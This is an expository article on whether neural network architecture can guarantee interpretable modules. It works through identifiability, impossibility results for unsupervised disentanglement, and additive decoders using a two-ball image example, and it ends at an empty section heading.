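# Can a Neural Network's Architecture Guarantee That Its Modules Carry Meaningful Features?

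## Modules, features and the four things a guarantee could mean

A neural network computes its output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers, and training sets the weights that determine what each layer does. Nothing in ordinary training makes any of the intermediate numbers stand for something a person could name. Some designers therefore divide the network before training into separate blocks of internal variables, streams, attention heads or expert subnetworks, hoping that each part will come to carry one intelligible feature. The question is what such a division can guarantee before anyone inspects the trained network.

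Interpretability by design, or intrinsic interpretability, means building a network so that its parts are interpretable. It is more common to train an ordinary network and analyse it afterwards with outside tools. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that most of these tools only approximate the network, so their explanations don't fully match its actual computation. They propose building interpretable parts into the computation itself, so that changing a part changes the output. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, add that when a researcher disables one component of a standard network, other components can take over its work, and the experiment then reveals little about what the component did. They conclude that the architecture should enforce interpretability.

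Both arguments are good reasons to want parts that matter to the output, but neither shows that those parts will also be meaningful. A block of variables can be essential to a network's predictions and still hold a mixture that people can't interpret.

### Two balls and a vocabulary

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Each image in a large collection shows two balls on a plain background. Four numbers determine each image: the horizontal and vertical positions of the first ball (x₁, y₁) and of the second (x₂, y₂). A network has an encoder, which reduces an image to four internal ("latent") variables, and a decoder, which turns those variables back into an image. Training adjusts both until the redrawn images match the originals. The designer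 has split the four latent variables into two blocks of two, A and B, and wants each block to encode the position of a different ball.

A *factor* is one of the variables assumed to have generated the data, such as y₁, the height of the first ball. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this word is a pronoun". A network's features need not match the factors. For example, a network trained on the ball images might represent "the balls are touching", which depends on all four factors but is not itself a factor.

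The word "feature" is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes cases they wanted to include, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding network relies on but no chemist has yet described. They loosely adopted the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

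A *module* is any part of a network that its designer has set apart, like block A. A *channel* is a group of coordinates in a network's internal vector that the wiring keeps from mixing with the others. For example, Kerce and Fox's language model has an internal vector of 516 coordinates and six attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. Each head has its own 86 coordinates. In the most isolated version, the weight matrices that transform the content held in those coordinates are block-diagonal, meaning that no weights link one head's coordinates to another's. The matrices that determine which positions each head takes information from remain dense. The model is a variant of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, in which all layers read from and add to one shared vector, the *residual stream*.

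In a *disentangled representation*, each part depends on only one factor or one group of factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a standard set of synthetic images that vary in object size, object shape, object color, wall color, floor color and viewing angle. In a disentangled representation of these images, the variable for shape changes when the object's shape changes but not when the wall color does.

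A network uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions, and when each feature was rarely active, the network arranged all five as the points of a pentagon. The overlap causes *interference*, which means that reading off one feature also picks up some of its neighbors. A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated features, such as red patches and dog snouts, and *monosemantic* if it responds to one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a consequence of permissive architectures, and therefore as something a designer might constrain, but they caution that current designs make networks easier to analyse without making them fully understandable.

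Polysemantic units do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-neuron counterexample. It starts with two features stored along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and rotates both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. The same rotation will reappear inside a block of the two-ball network.

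### What counts as architecture

Images of two balls can be encoded in many equally accurate ways, so something other than accuracy has to determine which encoding the network learns. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm prioritize one solution over another independently of the observed data. That definition covers much more than wiring, but here an *architectural* inductive bias is a restriction, fixed by the wiring alone, on which functions the network can compute. In the two-ball network, it could be a decoder that draws one picture from block A and another from block B, then adds the two.

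A regularizer works through the training objective instead. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates the difference with image networks. A convolutional network is a fully connected network with most connections deleted and the rest forced to share weights, so that the same small filter applies everywhere in the image. No setting of the remaining weights can undo these constraints. A regularizer keeps every connection and adds a penalty for using the ones a convolutional network would lack. Disentanglement research has relied heavily on penalties. The well-known β-VAE increases the weight on a term that pushes latent variables towards independence. Wang and colleagues report that a larger weight gives more disentangled variables but worse reconstructions.

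Data assumptions and labels can also help make modules readable, and their effects are easy to confuse with those of architecture. A data assumption is a claim about how the images arose, such as that the balls move independently, or that the collection includes pairs of images in which only one ball has moved. A label is information that a person supplies about each example. Concept bottleneck models, which Gao and colleagues describe, use labels to train a middle layer to predict concepts that people have annotated. In the strict version, the final answer depends only on those predictions. When a modular network trained with labels or paired images has readable modules, the architecture may be only a small part of the reason.

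Wilson thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. In experiments he cites, a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as a built-in one when the data had the symmetry exactly, and significantly better when the data had it only approximately. This is a serious argument about accuracy, but it has less force against someone who wants a guarantee, because a soft preference leaves every unwanted solution available, and training may still end at one of them. However, built-in restrictions can also fail in practice. Convolutional networks are supposed to respond to a shifted image with a correspondingly shifted internal pattern, but sampling the image on a coarse grid creates artifacts that break this property. Wilson notes that trained vision transformers, which lack the restriction, can end up satisfying this property more closely.

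### Four claims

"Each module carries one meaningful thing" can mean at least four things, listed here in order of how much they reveal about meaning.

1. A module can receive information only from certain inputs.
2. Each module recovers one group of the true factors.
3. Each coordinate inside a module carries one factor.
4. What a module carries is a concept that a person would recognize.

Anyone who can read a network's code can check where a module's information comes from, even before the network is trained. In a few settings, this is enough to establish what the module is about. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) discusses neural additive models, which give each column of a table its own small network and add up the results. A subnetwork whose only input is the column headed "age" can only be about age, so the column's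 heading also labels the subnetwork. However, these models miss every effect that depends on two columns jointly.

Pixels have no such headings. Suppose the two-ball encoder consists of two unconnected networks that both receive the whole image, one producing block A and the other block B. Block A could then hold the two horizontal positions, x₁ and x₂, while block B holds the vertical positions, y₁ and y₂. A decoder that can combine all four numbers will redraw every image perfectly, even though neither block represents a single ball.

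Even the claim about wiring may hold for only some paths. In Kerce and Fox's isolated design, the content that a head copies stays within its channel, but which positions the head attends to depends on all the coordinates together. Information from one channel can therefore still influence another.

The usual standard for blocks that separate the balls is block-identifiability. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) defines it for a single group of factors: the learned block must contain all and only the information about the true group, so that an invertible function maps one to the other. If the group is the first ball's position, a block with x₁ alone fails because it leaves out part of that position, and a block that also encodes the second ball's height fails because it includes information from outside the group.

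A block can pass this test and still have unreadable coordinates. Suppose block A holds the sum x₁ + y₁ and the difference x₁ − y₁. With the first ball at (3, 1), the block contains (4, 2). Half the sum and half the difference of those numbers give back 3 and 1, so no information is lost. But moving the ball to the right changes both coordinates, and so does raising it. Lachapelle and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, which separates the balls from each other but leaves the axes that describe each ball arbitrary. Apart from a change of scale and a flip, this is the 45-degree rotation from Shi and colleagues' example. Block A has two dimensions for two factors, so superposition does not cause the mixing.

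Finally, even if every coordinate carries exactly one factor, whether a person would recognize it depends on what the factors were. If a machine made the images by sliding each ball along two slanted rails, the factors would be rail positions, and a network that recovered them perfectly would have no coordinate for a ball's height. Someone who didn't know about the rails would call the representation entangled. A concept that a person cares about also may not fit within one module. For example, "the balls are about to collide" depends on the modules for both balls. Barez and colleagues even allow for concepts that are stable and reusable inside a network but have no natural human description.

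The four claims do not form a chain in which each implies the next, though. A fully connected network might happen to put the first ball in its first two latent variables, and a network trained on labels can have coordinates that people can name without any theory of how the data arose. Finding meaningful modules in a modular network is therefore weak evidence that the modular design produced them, unless a comparable network without that design lacks them.

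### Identifiable up to what?

The claims about recovering factors have a precise form. Write z for the true factors of an image and f for the true decoder, so that the image is x = f(z). Now take any invertible map v that scrambles four numbers into four others. Define a second decoder g = f∘v, which applies v and then f, and give it the latent variables w = v⁻¹(z). Then

g(w) = f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z) = x.

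The second model produces exactly the same images from different internal variables, so no number of images is enough to tell the two apart. If v mixes the balls, only one of the models has tidy blocks. Unless something rules out maps like v, data alone cannot determine the factors.

A guarantee rules them out. A model is *identifiable up to a class of transformations* if any two allowed versions that fit the data equally well differ only by a transformation in that class. In symbols, if f and f∘v are both allowed and fit equally well, then v must lie in the class. A smaller class makes the guarantee stronger.

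| Class that v must lie in | What remains unknown | Result for the two balls |
|---|---|---|
| The identity only | Nothing | The latent variables equal x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ |
| Reorderings, with an invertible remapping of each coordinate separately | Order and scale | Each latent variable holds one position of one ball |
| Reorderings of whole blocks, with any invertible remapping inside each | Which block is which, and the axes inside it | Each block holds one ball |
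| All invertible maps | How the information is divided up | The four variables together fix the image |

Restricting the decoder, the distribution of the latent variables, or both can shrink the class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that, under general conditions, a transformation v remains possible exactly when it turns one allowed decoder into another and one allowed latent distribution into another. Two classical methods with linear decoders illustrate the second condition. Factor analysis assumes that the latent variables follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which is the same after any rotation, so rotations remain possible and the axes stay undetermined. Independent component analysis assumes independent, non-Gaussian variables, which leaves only reorderings and rescalings. The decoders are equally restricted in both cases, so the improvement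 comes entirely from an assumption about the data. To credit the architecture with a guarantee, one has to show that the restriction on decoders excluded the other transformations.

This definition relates the learned variables to the assumed factors, but does not require those factors to be ones a person would recognize. Xi and Bloem-Reddy are wary even of the phrase "true factors", because it assumes that the latent variables are objectively real and that the model class contains the process that generated the data. They also point out that identifiability is a property of the limit of infinite data. With a finite collection of images and an imperfect fit, a network can fall short of what the theorem guarantees.

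They would rather ask what someone wants to do with the representation. To move the second ball to its position in another image, it is enough for each block to hold one ball. Someone can then copy block B from the other image and leave block A unchanged, provided the decoder handles the new combination correctly. Adjusting a single latent variable to raise the first ball without shifting it sideways requires more, because some coordinate of block A has to encode only height.

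## Why data alone cannot determine the factors

The two-ball images cannot determine which internal variables a network should use, because a decoder can undo any invertible scrambling of those variables. If the balls move independently, the designer can require the latent variables to be independent too. This requirement would identify the factors if every scrambled version violated it. That holds for linear decoders and non-Gaussian factors, which is why independent component analysis works, but not when the decoder can be any function.

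### Independence is easy to manufacture

Nonlinear independent component analysis is the problem of recovering independent factors from data alone, assuming that an unknown smooth, invertible function mixed them to produce the data. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the technique behind the proof to a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

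Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. We can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile has the same uniform distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together still determine the weight. But we can also start with an arbitrary mixture of height and weight, pair it with each person's weight percentile among people with the same value of that mixture, and again get two independent variables. Almost any function of the data can therefore pass as an independent component.

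Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the recipe produces independent variables even when the true factors were dependent. So finding independent latent variables is not evidence that they are the true factors.

### A rotation that leaves no trace

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a version for disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. By their Theorem 1, if two or more independent factors have a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one maps turn them into new variables with the same joint distribution, even though every new variable depends on every original factor at almost every point.

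A plain rotation would not be enough to prove this. Suppose that x₁ and x₂, the horizontal positions of the two balls, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that their possible values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. Near a corner of the diamond, an extreme value of one variable forces the other towards the middle, so the two are no longer independent and a learner could detect the rotation. The proof avoids this by first giving the factors a distribution that looks the same from every angle:

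1. Replace each factor with its percentile, using its cumulative distribution function F.
2. Replace each percentile with the number that has that percentile in a standard Gaussian distribution, using the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function Φ.
3. Rotate the resulting vector with a matrix R.
4. Turn the rotated numbers back into percentiles with Φ, and then into values on the original scales with F⁻¹.

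In symbols, the new variables are

w = F⁻¹(Φ(R Φ⁻¹(F(z)))).

This is one choice of the map v⁻¹ from the previous section, and v reverses it by rotating the other way. The joint density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the center, so the rotation leaves it unchanged. The last step then restores the factors' original distribution.

For factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, F changes nothing, and a 45-degree rotation sends (a, b) to ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The numbers are easy to follow:

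| | Both balls at 0.5 | Only x₁ moved to 0.9 | Only x₂ moved to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian values | (0, 0) | (1.28, 0) | (0, 1.28) |
| After the rotation | (0, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (−0.91, 0.91) |
| New variables | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.82) | (0.18, 0.82) |

Moving only the first ball changes both new variables from 0.5 to about 0.82. Across the whole collection, however, the new variables are independent and uniform, just like the true positions, and the decoder f∘v produces the same images from them with the same frequencies. A penalty on dependence between latent variables therefore does not favor the true positions.

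Any representation disentangled with respect to the ball positions is therefore entangled with respect to w, and the images are equally consistent with either the ball positions or w being the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that the result holds even with infinite data.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as a slight variation on Darmois. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), lists what the theorem adds to the 1999 result. The 1999 result establishes that other solutions exist, and Theorem 1 guarantees that some of them are completely entangled. The theorem also covers data that depend partly on chance and data with more dimensions than there are factors, such as images.

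### Drawing block boundaries changes nothing

The problem remains even if a designer only wants one ball per block. Block-identifiability allows scrambling inside a block, but the rotation in the table mixes x₁ with x₂, so it puts information about both balls into both blocks.

The matrices in Locatello and colleagues' proof mix all the factors together. For four factors, one such matrix has ½ in every diagonal entry and −½ everywhere else. (It is strictly a reflection, which preserves the Gaussian distribution just as well.) If all four positions start at 0.5 and the first ball moves right until x₁ is 0.9, the latent variable in x₁'s place rises to about 0.74 and the other three fall to about 0.26. Two of these belong to block B, which should have held only the second ball's position.

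Calling the first two latent variables "block A" does not prevent this, because the name does not change which functions the network can compute. Splitting the encoder in two does not help either, because each half still receives the whole image and can compute its own part of w. An unrestricted decoder can then undo the mixing.

### Which premises can an architecture deny?

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the factors are independent, that the decoder can be any function, and that the learner receives only separate, unordered observations.

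The assumption that factors are independent is often false. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand. But dropping the assumption does not make the factors identifiable. The paper cites earlier work showing that even knowing the factors' exact distribution would not be enough, because a smooth map can move points along surfaces of equal density without changing the distribution. Changing a network's architecture does not change how the factors are distributed in the world.

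Richer observations help. In a video, each ball's position depends on where that ball was a moment ago, so a learner can require each latent variable to be independent of the others' past values as well as their present ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that these many extra constraints can make the factors identifiable. Labels and other side information can help in a similar way. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from the 1999 result and credits such auxiliary variables with resolving it. A modular network can use all of this information, but the information has to come from the data.

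The remaining option is to restrict the decoder, which an architecture can do. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that assumptions about the mixing process alone can be enough to recover individual factors without auxiliary variables, up to their order and an invertible remapping of each. Additive decoders, the subject of the next section, use a restriction of this kind to separate whole blocks of factors.

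### The restriction also has to be true

Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs biases on both the model and the data. A bias on the model narrows the solutions that training can reach. If the data doesn't have the matching structure, the remaining solutions will be wrong.

Suppose a designer restricts the network to a small class of decoders that includes the entangled decoder f∘v but excludes the true decoder f. Training could still fit the images perfectly, and the solution might even be unique, so that every run gave the same latent variables. But those variables would be w rather than the ball positions, and no test on the images could detect the mistake.

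A proof that a restricted architecture is identifiable therefore shows that if the true decoder belongs to the class, the network recovers the factors up to the stated transformations. Whether the decoder belongs to the class is a question about the world, and researchers have to answer it with knowledge that the images do not contain. This is easy for synthetic images, because the researcher wrote the program that drew them, but much harder for photographs or text.

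### Twelve thousand models

Theorem 1 concerns arbitrary data, so existing methods might still do well on the data that people actually use. Locatello and colleagues tested six of the leading methods of the time on seven image datasets. Each method was a variational autoencoder (VAE) with an added or reweighted penalty to encourage disentanglement. A VAE's encoder represents each image as a point surrounded by random noise, and the training objective penalizes encodings that stray from a standard Gaussian distribution. They trained each method on each dataset at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, which produced more than 12,000 models. The seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights.

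They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones. The penalties mostly reduced correlations between the noisy latent variables, as designed. But researchers normally use the noise-free means as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

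This matters more because people can't tell the good models from the bad without labels. All six measures require the true factors, which an unsupervised learner doesn't have. Quantities that people can compute without labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. The researchers also chose settings on one dataset, where they had labels, and used them on another. The resulting models matched or beat randomly chosen ones in 59.3% of trials, and in only 54.9% when the measure also changed. Even with good settings, the researchers would not have known which seeds had worked.

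The study is several years old and provides little evidence about modular design. It compared training objectives, using the same convolutional architecture and ten latent variables for every model. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended it to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and reached the same main conclusions.

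### Why β-VAEs often worked anyway

Some of these models did disentangle the factors, far more often than if their rotations had been chosen at random. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this to a restriction on the encoder. The ideal VAE objective has the same value however the latent variables are rotated. In practice, designers let the encoder set how much noise to add to each latent variable, but not how the noise is correlated across variables. This restriction, probably adopted for computational convenience, makes the objective depend on the rotation.

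Noise makes reconstructions worse, but the training objective penalizes removing it, so the network in effect has a limited amount of precision to divide among its latent variables. Consider a decoder that turns two latent variables a and b into three outputs, 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. The outputs depend strongly on a and weakly on b, so the network can store a precisely and b roughly. For a fixed total precision, the smallest error that the noise can cause is 24.5 in suitable units. If the encoder instead rotates a and b by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the smallest error rises to 52.4, because the outputs now depend strongly on both variables and the network can't store either one roughly without a large error.

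Training therefore favors latent variables with very unequal effects. Rolínek and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the objective, that in the best solutions small changes to different latent variables change the image in perpendicular directions. In mathematical terms, the decoder's *Jacobian*, which lists how a small change in each latent variable changes the image, has orthogonal columns. Principal component analysis (PCA), a classical method, similarly finds the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. When the researchers allowed correlated noise, the disentanglement score on a standard dataset of simple shapes fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder.

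But why should the directions of greatest variation coincide with factors such as object size or wall color? Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, argue that in the standard datasets they simply happen to. They trained a network to make small changes to every image, chosen so that an entangled encoding would become the cheaper one. The changes left the underlying factors intact. On Shapes3D, a dataset of colored objects in a room, the β-VAE's average score fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same maximum size left it at 0.66. (On the dataset of simple shapes the contrast was weaker, because noise alone also did some damage.)

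SlowVAE, which uses temporal structure and has an identifiability proof, fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Another method that uses the order of images in time, but isn't a VAE, rose from 0.44 to 0.47. Much of SlowVAE's original score seems to have come from the same lucky alignment, not from the structure used in its proof. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't establish that a network's guarantee explains its performance.

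These results fit the requirement for biases in both the model and the data. The encoder's restricted noise provides a preference, and the datasets happen to align with it. Because this preference is soft, it penalizes entangled solutions but does not exclude them. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real-world data also align with it.

### Decoders that preserve small distances

Requiring the decoder to be a *local isometry* is a stricter condition, and it excludes the entangled solutions. A decoder is a local isometry if any small step in the factors changes the image by the same amount as the step, whatever its direction and starting point. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube is a local isometry because it bends the paper without stretching it. In terms of the decoder's Jacobian J, the condition is JᵀJ = I.

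Suppose the true decoder f and the scrambled decoder f∘v are both local isometries. Then v must be one too, because f cannot correct any stretching that v introduces. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that a map like v, from four numbers to four numbers, can preserve small distances only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift. This rules out the construction behind Theorem 1, which stretches the factors to make them Gaussian and then squeezes them back. Ordinary independent component analysis can detect the remaining rotations and reflections when the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, as it does with the diamond.

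When the data have only as many dimensions as there are factors, the same theorem forces f to be linear apart from a shift, which makes the condition useless. Images have far more pixels than factors, so f can meet the condition and still be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Horan and colleagues (2021) with applying the idea to this case.

The two-ball images nearly satisfy the condition. If the balls are round and the same size, moving either one a small distance changes the pixels by about the same amount wherever it is, and the two balls change different pixels until they touch. If the balls appeared larger nearer the camera, the same movement would change the image more there than farther away, and the condition would fail.

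Some researchers drop the requirement of equal step sizes and keep only the perpendicular directions. Gresele and colleagues motivate this with microphones recording several people at a party, where nobody has fine-tuned one speaker's position to another's. Their criterion rules out a large class of the known counterexamples. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) goes further and proves that an orthogonal Jacobian and independent factors together give identifiability. It presents this as a direct challenge to the impossibility result and as part of the explanation for the success of VAEs. However, the two theorems are compatible, because Theorem 1 is about arbitrary decoders and the newer result excludes most of them.

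These arguments recover individual factors from one undivided set of latent variables, without using modules. The geometry of the decoder makes this recovery possible.

### Coarse recovery from jumps in the density

Barin-Pacela and colleagues aim to recover the factors less precisely rather than restrict the decoder further. They allow dependent factors and any smooth, invertible decoder with a smooth inverse. Their key assumption is that the density of the factors jumps at certain values. For example, people are usually standing or lying down and seldom lean at 45 degrees, so the density of a person's angle changes sharply between these positions, whatever the background color.

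A smooth invertible map can bend the surface where a jump occurs but cannot remove the jump or create a new one. If the true jumps form a grid aligned with the factors' axes, a learner can look for latent variables whose jumps also form an aligned grid. The theorem guarantees that the cells of the two grids correspond, apart from the order and direction of the axes. The theorem requires at least one jump along every axis and some conditions on how the jumps intersect. For example, if each coordinate of each ball has a jump at the middle of the image, the learner could recover which half of the image each ball was in, horizontally and vertically, but not its exact position within that half.

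This does not contradict Theorem 1. Where a density jumps, the cumulative distribution function has a sharp corner, so the map that Theorem 1 constructs has corners too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues allow only smooth maps, which excludes this map. Requiring smoothness therefore restricts the network, though only mildly, and networks made of piecewise linear units do not meet the requirement. Their result still depends mainly on the assumption about the data.

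There is little practical evidence so far. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a grid of sharp density changes in a NASA catalog of planets outside the solar system, using the planets' radii and the brightness of their stars. But a finite sample can only show steep changes, not true jumps. Their proof-of-concept experiment recovered factors that a linear map had mixed. They also proposed a training criterion for nonlinear mixing but left thorough tests of it to future work.

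## Additive decoders: a structure that provably separates blocks

An architecture can rule out scrambled solutions if its decoder cannot express them. In the decoder that Lachapelle and colleagues study, each block of latent variables produces its own image, and the output is the sum of these images. If the true decoder also works this way and some further conditions hold, every such network that reconstructs the images perfectly must put each ball in its own block. The proof uses no labels or video and allows the balls' positions to depend on each other.

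### One picture per block

A decoder f is *additive* for a given division of the latent variables into blocks if

f(z) = Σ_B f_B(z_B),

where z_B contains the variables in block B and each f_B produces a full-size image. For the two balls, this means f(z) = f_A(x₁, y₁) + f_B(x₂, y₂). On a black background, f_A can draw the first ball and f_B the second, because adding black changes nothing. A designer can enforce the formula by giving each block its own decoder network and connecting the networks only at the final addition.

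This rules out the arrangement in which block A holds both horizontal positions and block B both vertical ones. Keep the second ball still, out of the way, and place the first ball at each corner of a rectangle in turn. With this arrangement, an additive decoder always satisfies

f(left, low) + f(right, high) = f(left, high) + f(right, low),

because both sides add up the same four block pictures: A's for left and right, and B's for low and high. But the pixels at the lower left corner are bright only in the first of the four images, so the two sides of the equation can't match there. No additive decoder can produce these images from blocks arranged this way. When each block holds one ball, the problem disappears. Moving the second ball then changes the same pixels by the same amounts wherever the first ball is.

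### What the theorems assume

The first theorem needs six assumptions:

- The true decoder and the learned decoder are both additive, with the same division into blocks.
- The network has exactly as many latent variables as there are factors.
- Both decoders are one-to-one and twice continuously differentiable, with inverses that are equally smooth. The encoder is continuous.
- The factors vary continuously over a region, which is true whenever their distribution has a density. Factors that take only separate values, such as a count, violate this.
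- The network reconstructs the training images perfectly.
- The true decoder is "sufficiently nonlinear", a condition explained below.

The conclusion is local. Around any given image, a small change to one learned block changes only one ball. The second theorem makes the conclusion global, so that the same learned block corresponds to the same ball in every training image. It needs two more assumptions:

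- The set of possible training arrangements is path-connected, meaning that the balls can move gradually from any arrangement to any other without leaving the set.
- Each block's own decoder is one-to-one, in both the true and the learned model.

Some of these assumptions exclude ordinary cases. If the two balls look identical, swapping them leaves the image unchanged, so the true decoder isn't one-to-one. The balls therefore need to differ, for example in color. Superposition violates the second assumption, because a network that uses it represents more features than it has dimensions.

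None of the listed conditions requires the factors to be independent. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues still holds, but the scrambled decoder in its proof is not additive here, so the network cannot learn it.

### How the proof works

The argument is easiest to follow when the balls only move up and down, so the only factors are their heights, y₁ and y₂, and each block has one variable. The learned variables are a and b. Since reconstruction is perfect, the learned decoder applied to (a, b) gives the same image as the true decoder applied to the corresponding heights, and each height is a function of a and b. The proof has to show that neither height depends on both a and b.

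1. The learned decoder is additive, so the effect of changing a does not depend on b. At every pixel, its cross-derivative ∂²/∂a∂b is therefore zero.

2. The true decoder gives the same images, so its cross-derivative with respect to a and b must be zero too. By the chain rule,

   0 = f_A′ · ∂²y₁/∂a∂b + f_A″ · (∂y₁/∂a)(∂y₁/∂b) + f_B′ · ∂²y₂/∂a∂b + f_B″ · (∂y₂/∂a)(∂y₂/∂b).

3. The derivatives f_A′, f_A″, f_B′ and f_B″ are whole images, with a value for each pixel. Each is multiplied by a single number that is the same for all pixels. Sufficient nonlinearity means that the four images are linearly independent, so the only way to combine them into an all-zero image is to multiply each by zero. Hence (∂y₁/∂a)(∂y₁/∂b) = 0, and likewise for y₂.

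4. Each height therefore responds to at most one learned variable. It must respond to at least one, because the map between the learned variables and the heights is invertible. The two heights can't both respond to the same variable either, since the other variable would then have no effect.

The Jacobian of the map v from learned variables to true factors thus has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column.

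With larger blocks, the same calculation applies to every pair of learned variables from different blocks. It shows that no single coordinate of a ball responds to two blocks. But x₁ might still respond to block A and y₁ to block B, which would divide the first ball between them. The image ∂²f_A/∂x₁∂y₁ excludes this. If a is now any variable in block A and b any variable in block B, the number multiplying that image is

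(∂x₁/∂a)(∂y₁/∂b) + (∂x₁/∂b)(∂y₁/∂a),

and this must be zero as well. If x₁ responded only to block A and y₁ only to block B, the second product would always vanish, but the first would be nonzero for some choice of a and b. So both coordinates of a ball must respond to the same block. The Jacobian then has *block-permutation* form: each ball depends on one learned block, and different balls depend on different blocks.

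### Counting to ten

When the balls move in both directions, the nonlinearity condition involves five images per ball. Two are first derivatives, with respect to x and y. Three are second derivatives: twice with respect to x, twice with respect to y, and once with respect to each. In general, for d latent variables in blocks of size |B|, the number of images is

q = d + Σ_B |B|(|B| + 1)/2.

For two blocks of two latent variables each, q = 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Ten lists of numbers can be linearly independent only if each has at least ten entries, so the data must have at least ten observed dimensions. A 64-by-64-pixel color image has 12,288 dimensions.

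In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) constructed data with the minimum number of observed variables. Each of the two blocks has two factors, s and u, and contributes five numbers: s, u, s², su and u². A fixed 10-by-10 matrix mixes the resulting ten numbers into ten observed variables. The condition holds because each second derivative isolates a different quadratic term.

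Having many pixels makes the condition plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Lachapelle and colleagues checked it numerically for smooth images of two colored balls moving up and down. They scaled the four derivative images to unit length and computed the volume they span, which is 0 if the images are linearly dependent and 1 if they are all perpendicular. The volume never fell below about 0.97. This check requires access to the true decoder.

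The condition also requires that no block can be divided further. For example, the images might show two people who stand still and wave both arms, with one block intended for each person. The picture of each person is itself a sum, with one term for each arm. A network could therefore put the first person's left arm and the second person's right arm in one block, and the other two arms in the other block, and its decoder would still be additive. The theorem doesn't apply here because the cross-derivative for one person's two arms is zero at every pixel. In the theorem, a block is therefore a group of factors whose effects on the image don't separate into a sum, which may differ from what a person would call an object.

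Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, make this requirement explicit by assuming that every block is *irreducible*. They also prove a version of the theorem with a slightly weaker nonlinearity condition. This condition allows the second derivatives within a block to depend on each other, so ten observed dimensions are no longer a strict minimum.

### Why a linear decoder defeats the theorem

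Suppose the factors are the brightnesses of two lamps, z₁ and z₂, and three light sensors record z₁, z₂ and z₁ + z₂. This decoder is additive, since each lamp contributes a fixed pattern multiplied by its brightness:

f(z) = z₁(1, 0, 1) + z₂(0, 1, 1).

Now let the learned variables satisfy z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b. The same readings become

a(1, 1, 2) + b(1, −1, 0),

which is also additive. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly, but in the second, changing either variable changes both lamps.

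The same thing happens with any linear decoder f(z) = Az. Replacing A with AV, for any invertible matrix V, gives another linear decoder. Every linear decoder is a sum over its variables, so additivity excludes none of these replacements. In the proof, the second derivatives are all zero, so the linear independence in step 3 fails. A learner would need another condition to separate the lamps, such as independent and non-Gaussian brightnesses.

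A ball's position affects the image nonlinearly, because a pixel lights up as the ball passes over it and then goes dark again.

### From local to global separation

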